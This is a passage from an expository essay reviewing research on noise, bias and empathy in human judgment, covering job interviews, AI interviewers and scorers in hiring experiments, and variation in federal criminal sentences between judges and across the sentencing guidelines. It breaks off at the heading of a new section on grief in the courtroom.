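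Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, retell this case and ask why people keep their faith in such interviews. Part of their answer is *sensemaking*, the ability to build a coherent story about a person from almost anything the person says. They describe a woman who arrived for a job interview thinking she was five minutes early and got the job on the spot. One of the interviewers later praised her for staying composed even though she was 25 minutes late. Someone had given her the wrong time, and she did not know she was late. The panel had asked nothing that would have tested their impression of her, and could just as easily have decided that she was arrogant.

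To find out how far sensemaking goes, Dana and colleagues had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for a particular semester. Some interviewers could ask anything, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one version of the restricted interview, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through from answering truthfully to following a rule. She said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise.

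The trick was not obvious to the interviewers, although interviewees had worried it would be. Asked to rate from 1 to 4 whether they could infer a lot about the person, interviewers averaged 2.85 after random answers, 2.72 after truthful yes-or-no answers and 2.80 after a natural conversation. They also rated the random interview as slightly more useful for predicting grades. These differences were too small to be reliable, but they were the opposite of what we would expect if good interviewers noticed random answers.

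The interviewers also knew their interviewee's earlier grades, and the experimenters had told them that these were the best statistical predictor. Using the earlier average as the prediction would have given a validity of 0.65. The same participants' predictions had a validity of 0.61 when they had only background information about someone they had not met, and 0.31 when they had interviewed the person.

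Dana and colleagues attribute this to *dilution*, in which irrelevant information makes people rely less on the relevant information they have. Once an interviewer has learned that a candidate plays the cello and wants to live in Lisbon, a number seems a less adequate summary of her. In the lens model's terms, the interviewer has added cues of little value and given less weight to a good one. An interview that has some predictive value on its own can therefore make a decision worse if the firm already has better evidence.

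The size of the harm is uncertain. The experiment used only seven semester averages from five interviewees, and earlier grades predict later grades unusually well. Employers rarely have such a good predictor. In a second study, participants watched an interview instead of conducting it. Seeing the interview made almost no difference to their accuracy, although the combined data from both studies still showed harm. The evidence for sensemaking is stronger than the evidence for dilution. In a third study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

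The participants were also students, and people who hire for a living might be more wary. But *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study of hiring managers by Edgar Kausel and colleagues as part of the evidence that human evaluators are often overconfident. A further hint comes from McDaniel and colleagues, who expected interviewers to make better predictions when they could see applicants' test scores. Instead, they found a validity of 0.26 for these interviewers and 0.45 for those without the scores. They treated the result as tentative because, for most of the studies, they could not tell which group the interviewers belonged to.

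### Does rapport get in the way?

These problems can arise even when the interviewer feels nothing, but liking an applicant might make them worse. Suppose one interviewer also gave up work to nurse a parent, and warms to the payroll applicant when she explains the gap in her career. Another has never cared for anyone and spends the interview wondering whether her skills are out of date. If neither reaction has much to do with payroll work, her score depends on which interviewer she meets, which is noise. If most of the firm's interviewers come from similar backgrounds and warm to the same kind of person, their scores are biased toward that kind of person.

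Agreement between interviewers gives some indication of how much rapport could affect scores. When two people watch the same interview, their scores correlate at about 0.81. When they interview the same applicant separately, the correlation drops to about 0.52. McDaniel and colleagues calculate that 19% of the variation in scores comes from interviewers disagreeing about the same interview, and 29% from changes between one interview and the next. They attribute the 29% to applicants giving different answers. But the second interview also has a different interviewer, who may have put the applicant more or less at ease, so some of the 29% could come from differences in rapport.

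Rapport might also improve an interview. Among the older reviews that McDaniel and colleagues summarise, one from 1969 concluded that rapport affects how well interviews work, and one from 1965 concluded that interviewers can validly judge personal relations and motivation. A nervous applicant who relaxes will say more about what she can do. So the same warmth could draw out better information and then distort the interviewer's judgment of it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure how much interviewers liked each applicant, or how alike the two were, and compare this with later performance. The meta-analyses don't do that, so rapport and similarity are only plausible explanations for part of the failure.

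If warmth helps interviewers ask questions but makes them worse at judging candidates, an employer could assign the two tasks to different people, or one of them to a machine.

### When an AI agent asks the questions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The paper's 2025 version describes the design in detail. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent introduced itself as an AI and held the same kind of spoken interview as the recruiters, using the same guide. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

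The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that went directly to one kind of interviewer.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviewer increased offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. These are relative increases, and the 12% amounts to about one extra offer for every hundred applications. The recruiters don't appear to have made more offers by lowering their standards. Among the people who accepted an offer, about 60% of those the AI had interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the others. The 2026 version also reports that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

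In a survey, 61% of the firm's recruiters predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% predicted worse retention.

The transcripts suggest that the AI interviewed more consistently than the recruiters did. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. Part of that difference may reflect good sense on the recruiters' part, because they more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a basic requirement, such as living close enough to the site. Still, the human interviews varied a great deal even though they were supposed to be structured. Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's style "controlled variance" because it followed up on individual answers but kept to the plan. They argue that when many recruiters each interview in their own way, the differences add noise to the information the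 firm uses to decide.

Another possible explanation bears more directly on empathy. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, but when the AI conducted the interview, they judged it from a recording and a transcript. The experiment therefore changed both who conducted the interview and whether the judge had taken part in it, and some of the improvement may come from the judge's distance from the applicant. Recruiters also gave the interview less weight and the language test more weight when the AI had interviewed, much as someone worried about dilution would advise. A third group, in which one recruiter judged another recruiter's interviews, would have shown how much of the gain came from the AI.

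Jabarian and Henkel used interview transcripts to measure how closely each applicant's way of speaking matched the interviewer's. In the human interviews, this had no significant connection with who received an offer, which is some evidence against the idea that recruiters favour people who talk as they do. Applicants who often made small noises of attention or agreement did slightly worse. However, matching speech is only a rough sign of rapport, and these recruiters were working from a guide.

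Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. They found the conversation less natural, but were almost equally likely to accept an offer, and to recommend the firm to a friend, whether an AI or a person interviewed them. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, 3.30% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 5.98% after a human one. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, and they tended to have lower test scores than those who chose a person. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% because the system failed.

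The interviews were short and for entry-level jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month, in an industry where keeping someone for a month counts as success. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. All the applicants came through one firm, which made Jabarian its unpaid Chief AI Economist after the study ended. Because human recruiters made every hiring decision, the experiment compares two ways of collecting information and cannot show whether an AI would have chosen better from the same interviews.

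### When AI scores the answers

Avery and colleagues, a group led from Monash University, tested that second step. In 2024 they advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators, and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a live online interview, no interview, or an *asynchronous* interview, in which the applicant records answers to set questions. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. A year later the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found career records for 835 of those interviewed.

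The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job, whether they were in work and how senior they were. The researchers traced the difference to three patterns in the recruiters' scoring. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, as did their accuracy. An applicant's first answer influenced the recruiters' scores for later answers, while the AI judged each answer more independently. Recruiters also bunched their ratings together, which made it harder to tell applicants apart.

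This is a more direct comparison than Jabarian and Henkel's, but its criterion, whether an applicant found a job, is weaker. That depends on what other employers think of her, and they may be wrong about how well she will work. They may also be using the same software. Over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the platform at the time, so an applicant whom the tool scored highly in this study may have found work partly because it scored her highly elsewhere. Job performance ratings from supervisors who had never seen the scores would be a better criterion.

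The AI also gave higher scores than the recruiters did to women and to applicants from underrepresented racial groups (those other than White and Asian), and lower scores to men and to White and Asian applicants. A shortlist based on the AI's scores would have had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher and a share of applicants from underrepresented racial groups over 7 points higher. Without data on how each group later performed, these differences do not show whether the AI or the recruiters were biased.

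Other hiring tools may have the opposite effect. Avery and colleagues describe the research on AI résumé screening as mixed, with some researchers finding that these systems copy and amplify human prejudice and others finding that they improve the quality and diversity of hiring. An employer therefore cannot infer from the Monash result that a language model reading résumés will be fair to women or to Black applicants. It needs to test the system it plans to use, for instance by changing only the name on a résumé and checking whether the score changes.

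Interviewers' ratings also differ by race. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues gathered, White candidates scored higher than Black candidates by an average of 0.32 standard deviations in unstructured interviews and 0.23 in structured ones, compared with 0.79 on tests of general mental ability. As with the Monash scores, a gap does not by itself prove bias. But on these averages, a firm that switched from unstructured to structured interviews would predict performance more accurately and narrow the gap.

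Recorded interviews also reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with asking for no interview. Live online interviews reduced it by 17 points, though that group had only 94 applicants. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, and it put off many of the best-qualified applicants. In a follow-up experiment with over 600 people interested in the jobs, participants expected more competition when the interview was recorded and thought it less fair. An employer that adopts recorded interviews so that AI can score them may therefore judge applicants more accurately but lose some of the best ones before they are interviewed.

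## How much does a sentence depend on which judge gives it?

Judges punish for several reasons, so no single outcome can show whether a prison sentence was right. Hiring is different, because an employer can compare an interviewer's impressions with how the people she hired went on to perform. Suppose a judge gives a burglar two years. If the aim is to keep the public safe, his later arrests are some evidence of whether two years was enough. If the aim is to deter other burglars, the evidence is burglaries that never happened. If the aim is to give him what he deserves, nothing that happens later can show whether two years was right. Someone who knew all the facts would still have to decide how much each aim should count.

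Researchers can still measure disagreement, which sets a minimum for error because mean squared error is bias squared plus noise squared. If fifty judges' sentences for the burglar have a standard deviation of one year, their typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is at least a year, whatever the right sentence is. This assumes that there is one right sentence. Someone who thinks that anything from 18 months to three years would be just can ignore differences within that range, but no familiar theory of punishment makes the just sentence depend on which judge hears the case.

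### Fifty judges and twenty files

In 1974 the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont agreed to a test in which 50 of them sentenced the same 20 defendants on paper (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). For each defendant, they read a real presentence report, the background document that a probation officer writes for the judge, with the names changed. The organisers asked for cases that judges would not find unusual.

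| Offence | Most severe sentence | Median | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and racketeering | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

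In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case. Experience did not seem to help, since judges with more than five years on the federal bench also disagreed widely.

The stated terms exaggerate the differences in time served, because most prisoners left early on parole. The extortionist could have been paroled after one year under the mildest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. Judges may also have made different allowances for parole when they chose a term. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a scholar who reanalysed the data and attributed much of the apparent difference to this.

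The judges also never met the defendants, and knew that nobody would serve these sentences. Partridge and Eldridge accept that this may have made the judges less careful and so exaggerated their disagreement. But they doubt that meeting the defendants would have brought the judges closer together. A likeable defendant might have received a shorter sentence from everyone, but it would be odd if his manner made the severe judges lenient and the lenient ones severe. Judges can therefore differ by years even when they haven't met the defendant. They may still have felt differently about him after reading the file, but testing that would take a different kind of experiment.

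### Three kinds of noise

A larger study avoided the parole problem by asking judges how long each offender should actually serve. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) analysed the answers of 208 federal judges to 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, record and plea. The average prison sentence was seven years.

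Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, use this study to introduce the idea of noise to newspaper readers. In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, they divide noise into three kinds:

- **Level noise** is variation in judges' average severity. One judge gives longer sentences than another across the board.
- **Pattern noise** is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Two judges who are equally severe on average may disagree about which of ten offenders deserves the longest sentence.
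- **Occasion noise** is variation within one judge. She might give the burglar a longer sentence when she is tired than she would have given him the day before.

Clancy and colleagues' analysis of prison terms fits this scheme fairly well.

| Source of variation in prison terms | Share | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case, as judges on average weigh them | 45% | None |
| Judges' average severity | 21% | Level |
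| Judges weighing particular facts differently | 22.8% | Pattern |
| Remainder | 11.2% | Mixed |

Based on the paper's figures, level noise and pattern noise together come to about 3.8 years, compared with an average sentence of seven years. The paper's sums of squares total 111,636 across 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases), which gives a variance of about 33.5 squared years. Level noise is 21% of that variance, or about 7.0, the square root of which is roughly 2.7 years. The same calculation gives 2.8 years for pattern noise. Adding the squares of the two and taking the square root gives the combined 3.8 years. Real sentences may vary less, because the invented cases used extreme values, such as a theft of either under $1,000 or over $100,000, and gave the judges far less information than a real file.

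About half of the pattern noise came from disagreement over how much worse bank robbery is than fraud. Partridge and Eldridge had found something similar when they ranked their 50 judges by severity in 13 cases. One judge gave the mildest sentence in one case and the second harshest in another, and only three judges were consistently severe or lenient. Replacing a few "hanging judges" would therefore have done little to make sentences consistent.

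Some of the disagreement was about what punishment is for. Clancy and colleagues asked judges to name the main goal of some of their sentences. For a young first offender who had led a bank robbery, 30% named deterring others, 25% rehabilitation, 23% deterring the offender himself, 12% retribution and 10% keeping him off the streets. In half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest sentences and those who wanted to rehabilitate him gave the shortest. This link between goals and sentence length is only suggestive, because judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, and the researchers used a loose test of statistical significance for several cases.

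Judges also brought settled attitudes to every case. Among the 116 judges whom interviewers asked all the relevant questions, about 40% of the variation in average prison sentences was associated with the region they worked in and their views on punishment and politics. Judges who called themselves liberal gave less prison time, and southern judges gave more.

Anyone who uses "a human judge" as the benchmark for an AI system therefore has to say which judge. A system that perfectly copied one of these 208 judges would often give a sentence years longer or shorter than another judge would give in the same case.

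### A grid with 258 boxes

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in Manhattan who helped to organise the 1974 experiment, complained in 1973 that judges' sentencing powers were "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to live by the rule of law. He objected to the ideal of fitting each sentence to the individual, which he thought conflicted with equality and consistency. Defenders of judicial empathy usually see that ideal as empathy's main advantage.

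Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which both liberals and conservatives supported. The Act created a Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. The guidelines centred on a grid of 258 boxes, according to Anderson and colleagues. A judge scored the seriousness of the crime on one axis and the offender's record on the other, and the box where they met gave a range of prison terms. The top of each range was about 25% above the bottom. A judge could go outside the range if the case was unusual in a way the Commission had not adequately considered, or if prosecutors asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped them.

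To find out whether this worked, Anderson and colleagues compared judges in the same courthouse, since many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, these judges should receive similar defendants, so a lasting difference between their average sentences must come from the judges. In 1986–87, the expected gap between two judges was 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, it was 11%, or 3.9 months. The percentage fell faster than the number of months because sentences got longer.

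This method detects only level noise. A judge who is hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters looks average, as does a colleague with the opposite habits. Because the grid fixed how much each fact should count, it probably reduced pattern noise too, so the true improvement may have been larger than the measured one.

Paul Hofer and colleagues found that the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. Both figures are far below Clancy and colleagues' 21%, but real defendants differ from one another much more than 16 invented ones do, so the same difference between judges makes up a smaller share of the total variation. The share also doesn't measure how much that difference matters to one defendant, who may lose a home because of a few months in prison.

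### What happened when the grid became advice

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007, *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the Commission's policy, and required appeal courts to defer more to sentencing judges.

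Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked over 600,000 defendants to their judges and again relied on random assignment. A defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 extra months in prison before *Booker* and 5.3 after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*. If judges' average sentences follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges in the later period is about six months, more than the 4.9 months Anderson and colleagues found before the guidelines existed. The comparison is rough, partly because Anderson and colleagues counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero.

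Later data also suggest that a sentence depends on the judge. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2019) compared judges with the average for their own city. According to VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities*, the differences between judges had grown in 25 of the 30 cities. The size of these differences varies greatly between courthouses. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* found seven courthouses where every judge had the same median prison sentence and five, including Philadelphia and Orlando, where the medians were more than five years apart.

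The guidelines still influence sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* shows that 51.5% of 66,036 federal sentences in fiscal year 2025 fell within the recommended range, up from a low of 41.9% in 2022. In 31.2% of cases, judges used the discretion *Booker* gave them to sentence outside the range, usually below it. The remaining sentences were departures that the guidelines allowed.

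The overall figure depends heavily on immigration cases, which made up 38% of the total. Judges stayed within the range in 69.8% of those, compared with 29.0% of drug trafficking cases. Without immigration cases, the overall figure falls to about 40%. Sentences within the range can still be inconsistent with each other, because the range depends on what the prosecutor chose to charge.

In November 2025 the Commission simplified the procedure to two steps, and the guidelines remain the starting point for every federal sentence (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Sentencing Process*, 2026).

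### The price of consistency

In 1987 Stephen Trott, a senior Justice Department official, urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. Seven years later, after becoming a judge, he told its new chairman that "the cure is worse than the disease". His colleagues seem to have agreed. In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal trial judges said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred mandatory ones. Judges have an interest in keeping their discretion, but they also saw the cases that the mandatory guidelines handled badly. The guidelines may assign the same sentencing range to two defendants who have little in common, which is also a kind of inequality.

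Restricting judges' discretion still left prosecutors with influence over sentences. They can often choose between charges, and some charges carry a mandatory minimum sentence that binds the judge. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a defendant who would face at least ten years if one prosecutor charged him and five if another did. This choice is much less visible than a judge's decision in open court. In the journal version of *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang finds that prosecutors appear to use mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge has the case. She argues that proposals to restrict judges again may overlook how much of the disparity comes from prosecutors.

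Mandatory guidelines can also make sentences consistently wrong. A critic quoted by Law360 said that the disparity after *Booker* came mostly from judges trying to be more lenient than "indisputably overly severe guidelines". If so, bias fell as noise rose. Suppose the guidelines gave all similar defendants six years when four would have been right. The mean squared error would be 2² = 4. If half of the judges then cut the sentence to four years and the rest kept to six, the sentence would depend on the judge, but the mean squared error would fall to 2. Nobody can confirm that this happened, since people disagree about whether four years is right. But the example shows why a smaller gap between judges does not by itself prove that sentencing has improved.

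The evidence on race is also mixed. Reports by the Sentencing Commission found larger racial differences after the guidelines became advisory. But in a research review, the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes a finding that racial disparities were generally lower when judges had more discretion. This may be because judges can use that discretion to soften unfair effects of charging decisions and mandatory penalties.

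### Lunch, football and the weather

The most famous evidence against human judges concerns passing moods. Kahneman and colleagues write that mood, fatigue and even the weather have "modest but detectable effects" on judges' decisions. Three studies have done the most to spread this idea, and some have held up better than others.

Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011), whose parole study McCallum cites, examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and that these prisoners were much less likely to win parole whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they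 controlled for legal representation.

Andreas Glöckner (2016) also pointed out that because granting parole takes longer than refusing it, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals, even if hunger has no effect on him. Glöckner's simulations suggest that the original study overestimated the effect. Hunger or fatigue may still matter a little, but the fall from 65% to almost nothing is not a credible measure of their effect.

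In a study of 207,000 cases, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian (2019) reported that American immigration judges made about 6.5% fewer decisions in applicants' favour when the day was 10°F hotter. Holger Spamann (2022) found errors in the data and the code. Correcting them cut the estimate by two thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the data to cover 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed direction. He also found no effect of temperature on federal criminal sentences.

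The football study is stronger. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) looked at juvenile court decisions in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012. In the week after Louisiana State University's team unexpectedly lost, judges imposed longer sentences, and the extra time fell mainly on Black defendants. Unexpected wins made no difference. The effect came from judges who had graduated from the university, as one would expect if disappointment was the cause, and the mix of cases can't easily explain that. But a strong team has few unexpected losses, so the result depends on a small number of weeks, however many children appeared in court. The study is plausible evidence that a judge's mood can affect a sentence, but it needs repeating with other teams and courts.

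Occasion noise is difficult to measure because a judge rarely sentences the same person twice. Even Clancy and colleagues' survey could not isolate it, because each judge sentenced all 16 offenders in one interview. A bad mood that lengthened every sentence would have looked like a severe temperament. *Sentencing Disparity* (McFatter, 1986) used a better design, in which nine state judges from Louisiana and Texas sentenced the same offenders on two occasions. Repeating that with a few hundred judges, and recording how they felt each time, would show how much a sentence depends on the occasion as well as on the judge.

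## Does empathy itself distort judgment?

Most studies of interviewers and judges did not record what anyone felt. But psychologists have tested empathy directly by giving all participants the same facts and asking only some of them to imagine how another person feels.

In a 1995 experiment, the best known of its kind, Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a fatally ill ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. The children ahead of her had waited longer or were in greater need. Batson's team asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt, then let both groups choose whether to move her up the list. About 33% of the objective group moved her up, compared with 73% of those who imagined her feelings.

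The participants who favoured Sheri agreed with the others that doing so was less fair and less moral. Batson concluded that empathy and justice are separate motives that can conflict. If so, empathy can lead someone to make an unfair decision without changing their view of what would be fair.

### The case against empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom both use this experiment to argue that empathy is a poor guide to moral decisions. In his 2011 article *Against Empathy*, Prinz argues that people can make moral judgments without empathy, that it favours whoever is near, similar or appealing, and that it is easy to manipulate. He cites research on mock trials in which people recommended harsher sentences when the victim expressed sadness and lighter ones when the defendant did. Prinz would rather rely on emotions such as guilt and anger at injustice. These may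 suit a campaign for reform, but it is not obvious that anger would serve a judge better than empathy.

Bloom objects only to affective empathy. He thinks cognitive empathy is useful but morally neutral. In *Against Empathy* (Carnegie Council, 2016), a talk about his book, he compares affective empathy to a spotlight. He says it makes people care more about whoever they focus on, but they tend to focus on people like themselves and empathize more easily with one person than with a thousand.

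One of Bloom's examples comes from criminal justice. When Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, the state let some prisoners out on temporary leave. One of them, Willie Horton, assaulted one person and raped another, and the state ended the programme. According to Bloom, analyses at the time suggested that the programme had reduced violent crime overall. Voters could feel for Horton's victims but not for the people who escaped attack because of the programme, since nobody knew who they were.

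Empathy for a victim can also make people more punitive. Bloom and his colleagues told participants about an invented atrocity in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists. The more empathic participants wanted a more aggressive response. Empathy may therefore lead a judge to shorten a burglar's sentence or lengthen it, depending on whether the judge feels the burglar's dread or the householder's fear. Telling judges to be more empathic does not tell them which to do.

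Bloom's alternative is *rational compassion*, which means caring about people's welfare and weighing costs and benefits to decide how to improve it. He gives the example of taking his uncle, who had cancer, to several doctors. His uncle preferred the ones who were calm, clear and respectful to any who might have mirrored his anxiety.

### One child or millions?

Many experiments support the claim that empathy favours a single named person, but the effect looks smaller than it once did. In a study published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey, then asked them to give some of it to a charity working in Africa. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

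In another of the experiments, participants who had just done some calculations gave Rokia $1.26, compared with $2.34 from those who had just described their feelings. Calculating first narrowed the gap because people gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims, so more reasoning does not guarantee more compassion.

Seungyoon Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results on this *identifiable victim effect* in 2016. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.10). If donations follow a bell curve, then about 53% of the time someone who reads about a single victim will give more than someone who reads about a group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was larger for some appeals, such as those with a photograph of a poor child.

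Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that journals had published successful experiments more often than failed ones. They also repeated two of the 2007 experiments with a larger online sample and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations, so the original result might still hold when people donate real money. But the evidence no longer supports the idea that showing people a victim's name and face reliably doubles what they give.

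Some of the evidence that people empathise less with outsiders comes from brain scans. In a European study by Grit Hein and colleagues, which Bloom describes, male football fans watched another man receive electric shocks. When the man supported the same team, the scans showed activity in areas that also respond to one's own pain. When he supported a rival team, this response was weaker, and areas associated with pleasure became more active. The fans could also choose to take on half of the other man's pain, and they were more willing to do so for a fellow supporter. These choices are better evidence than the scans, because the same brain area can be active for several reasons.

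### Would compassion do any better?

Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, replies that people have some choice about when they empathise. They avoid it when it would be painful or demand a sacrifice, and can extend it when they want to. In research with Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck, he found that people who believed they could develop empathy spent longer listening to an emotional story from someone of another race. A judge might therefore make a deliberate effort to imagine the life of a defendant unlike herself. But listening longer does not guarantee equal treatment, and a judge with forty cases to hear may not have time to correct her sympathies in each one.

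A different reply is that compassion depends on empathy. Masterson (2020), in *Against Bloom*, argues that empathy is indispensable for developing a moral conscience and continues to help refine moral concepts. He draws on Adam Smith, who did not divide fellow-feeling into emotional and cognitive parts. He also asks why a reflective kind of empathy could not do everything Bloom wants from rational compassion.

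He may be right about how people become moral, but it doesn't follow that a judge has to share each defendant's feelings when passing sentence. A surgeon may have gone into medicine because she couldn't bear to see people in pain, and still operate better when she doesn't feel their pain.

Batson's own experiment is a more awkward problem for Bloom, because it measured empathy by asking people how sympathetic, compassionate, tender, warm, soft-hearted and moved they felt. Those words describe concern for Sheri more than sharing her pain, so by Bloom's definitions the experiment is at least as much evidence against compassion as against affective empathy. The "rational" half of rational compassion protects the other children on the list by making the decision-maker consider them too. A decision-maker could apply the same check to empathy, as Masterson suggests.

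### Can judges put sympathy aside?

Judges usually say that they can keep their feelings out of their decisions. When senators asked Elena Kagan at her US Supreme Court confirmation hearing whether a judge should ever rely on feelings in a close case, she replied that "it's law all the way down." Justice William Brennan, however, credited his empathy for people on welfare with one of his most famous opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which concerned people at risk of wrongly losing their benefits.

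Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested whether judges are as detached as they claim. In six experiments, more than 1,800 judges read short hypothetical cases. Each case had two versions, which differed in how sympathetic one party was but not in the facts that should have decided the legal question.

In one case, a man from Peru had pasted a false US visa into his genuine passport, and judges had to decide whether he had forged an identification card. 44% of judges found that he had forged one if he had come to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment, compared with 60% if a drug cartel had sent him to hunt down a thief. In another case, judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt if the borrower had spent the money caring for a sick relative than on a spring-break holiday.

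These judges were interpreting the law, the part of their job where they are most certain that feelings have no place. But the experiments do not show that they empathised. A judge who rules against the cartel's man may be disgusted by him and feel nothing in particular for the father. Without a third version about an ordinary traveller, we cannot tell whether sympathy lowered one figure or hostility raised the other. Maroney (2015), in *Why Choose?*, objects to treating emotion and reason as alternatives. Maroney accepts that liking or disliking someone can sway a ruling that should depend only on the law, but says that this tells us little about judicial emotion more broadly.

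The cases were also short, and a paragraph about a sick child may have more influence when there is little else to read. Two later experiments gave judges fuller materials and much more time.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, adapted a real appeal from an international tribunal. Someone convicted of helping others to commit war crimes was challenging his conviction, and the invented briefs concentrated on a single legal issue. The researchers varied two things:

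- **The precedent.** An earlier decision supported either the conviction or the appeal, though only weakly.
- **The defendant.** The man was either more or less sympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance.

Combining two defendants with two precedents produced four versions of the case. Each of 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on one version, decided whether to uphold the conviction, and wrote down the reasons. The proportion of judges upholding the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so someone who read only those reasons could not have discovered that the defendant had affected the decisions.

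*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same task. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the students' did the opposite. Legal experience therefore did not protect the judges from the influence of sympathy, and it may even have made them more willing to start from the result they thought right and then find a legal argument for it.

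The 45-point gap is imprecise, however, because there were only about 16 judges for each defendant. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. Small experiments that produce a striking result also tend to exaggerate it, because only a large gap stands out from chance in a small sample.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, used a larger sample and registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, in which the judges had to work out which state's law applied. The researchers created eight versions of the case by varying which side the law favoured, whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard, and which side was more sympathetic. Each judge again saw only one version. The researchers found at best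 weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

Sympathy may have mattered in one experiment but not the other because a car accident arouses weaker feelings than a war crime, and because a civil case decides who pays, not who goes to prison. The difference may also be due to chance. With about 30 judges on each side, the second experiment would probably have detected a gap of 45 points, but it would have missed a gap of 16 points, like the one in the passport case, about three times out of four. The two results are compatible if sympathy has a moderate effect on judges that varies from case to case.

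### Bringing grief into the courtroom

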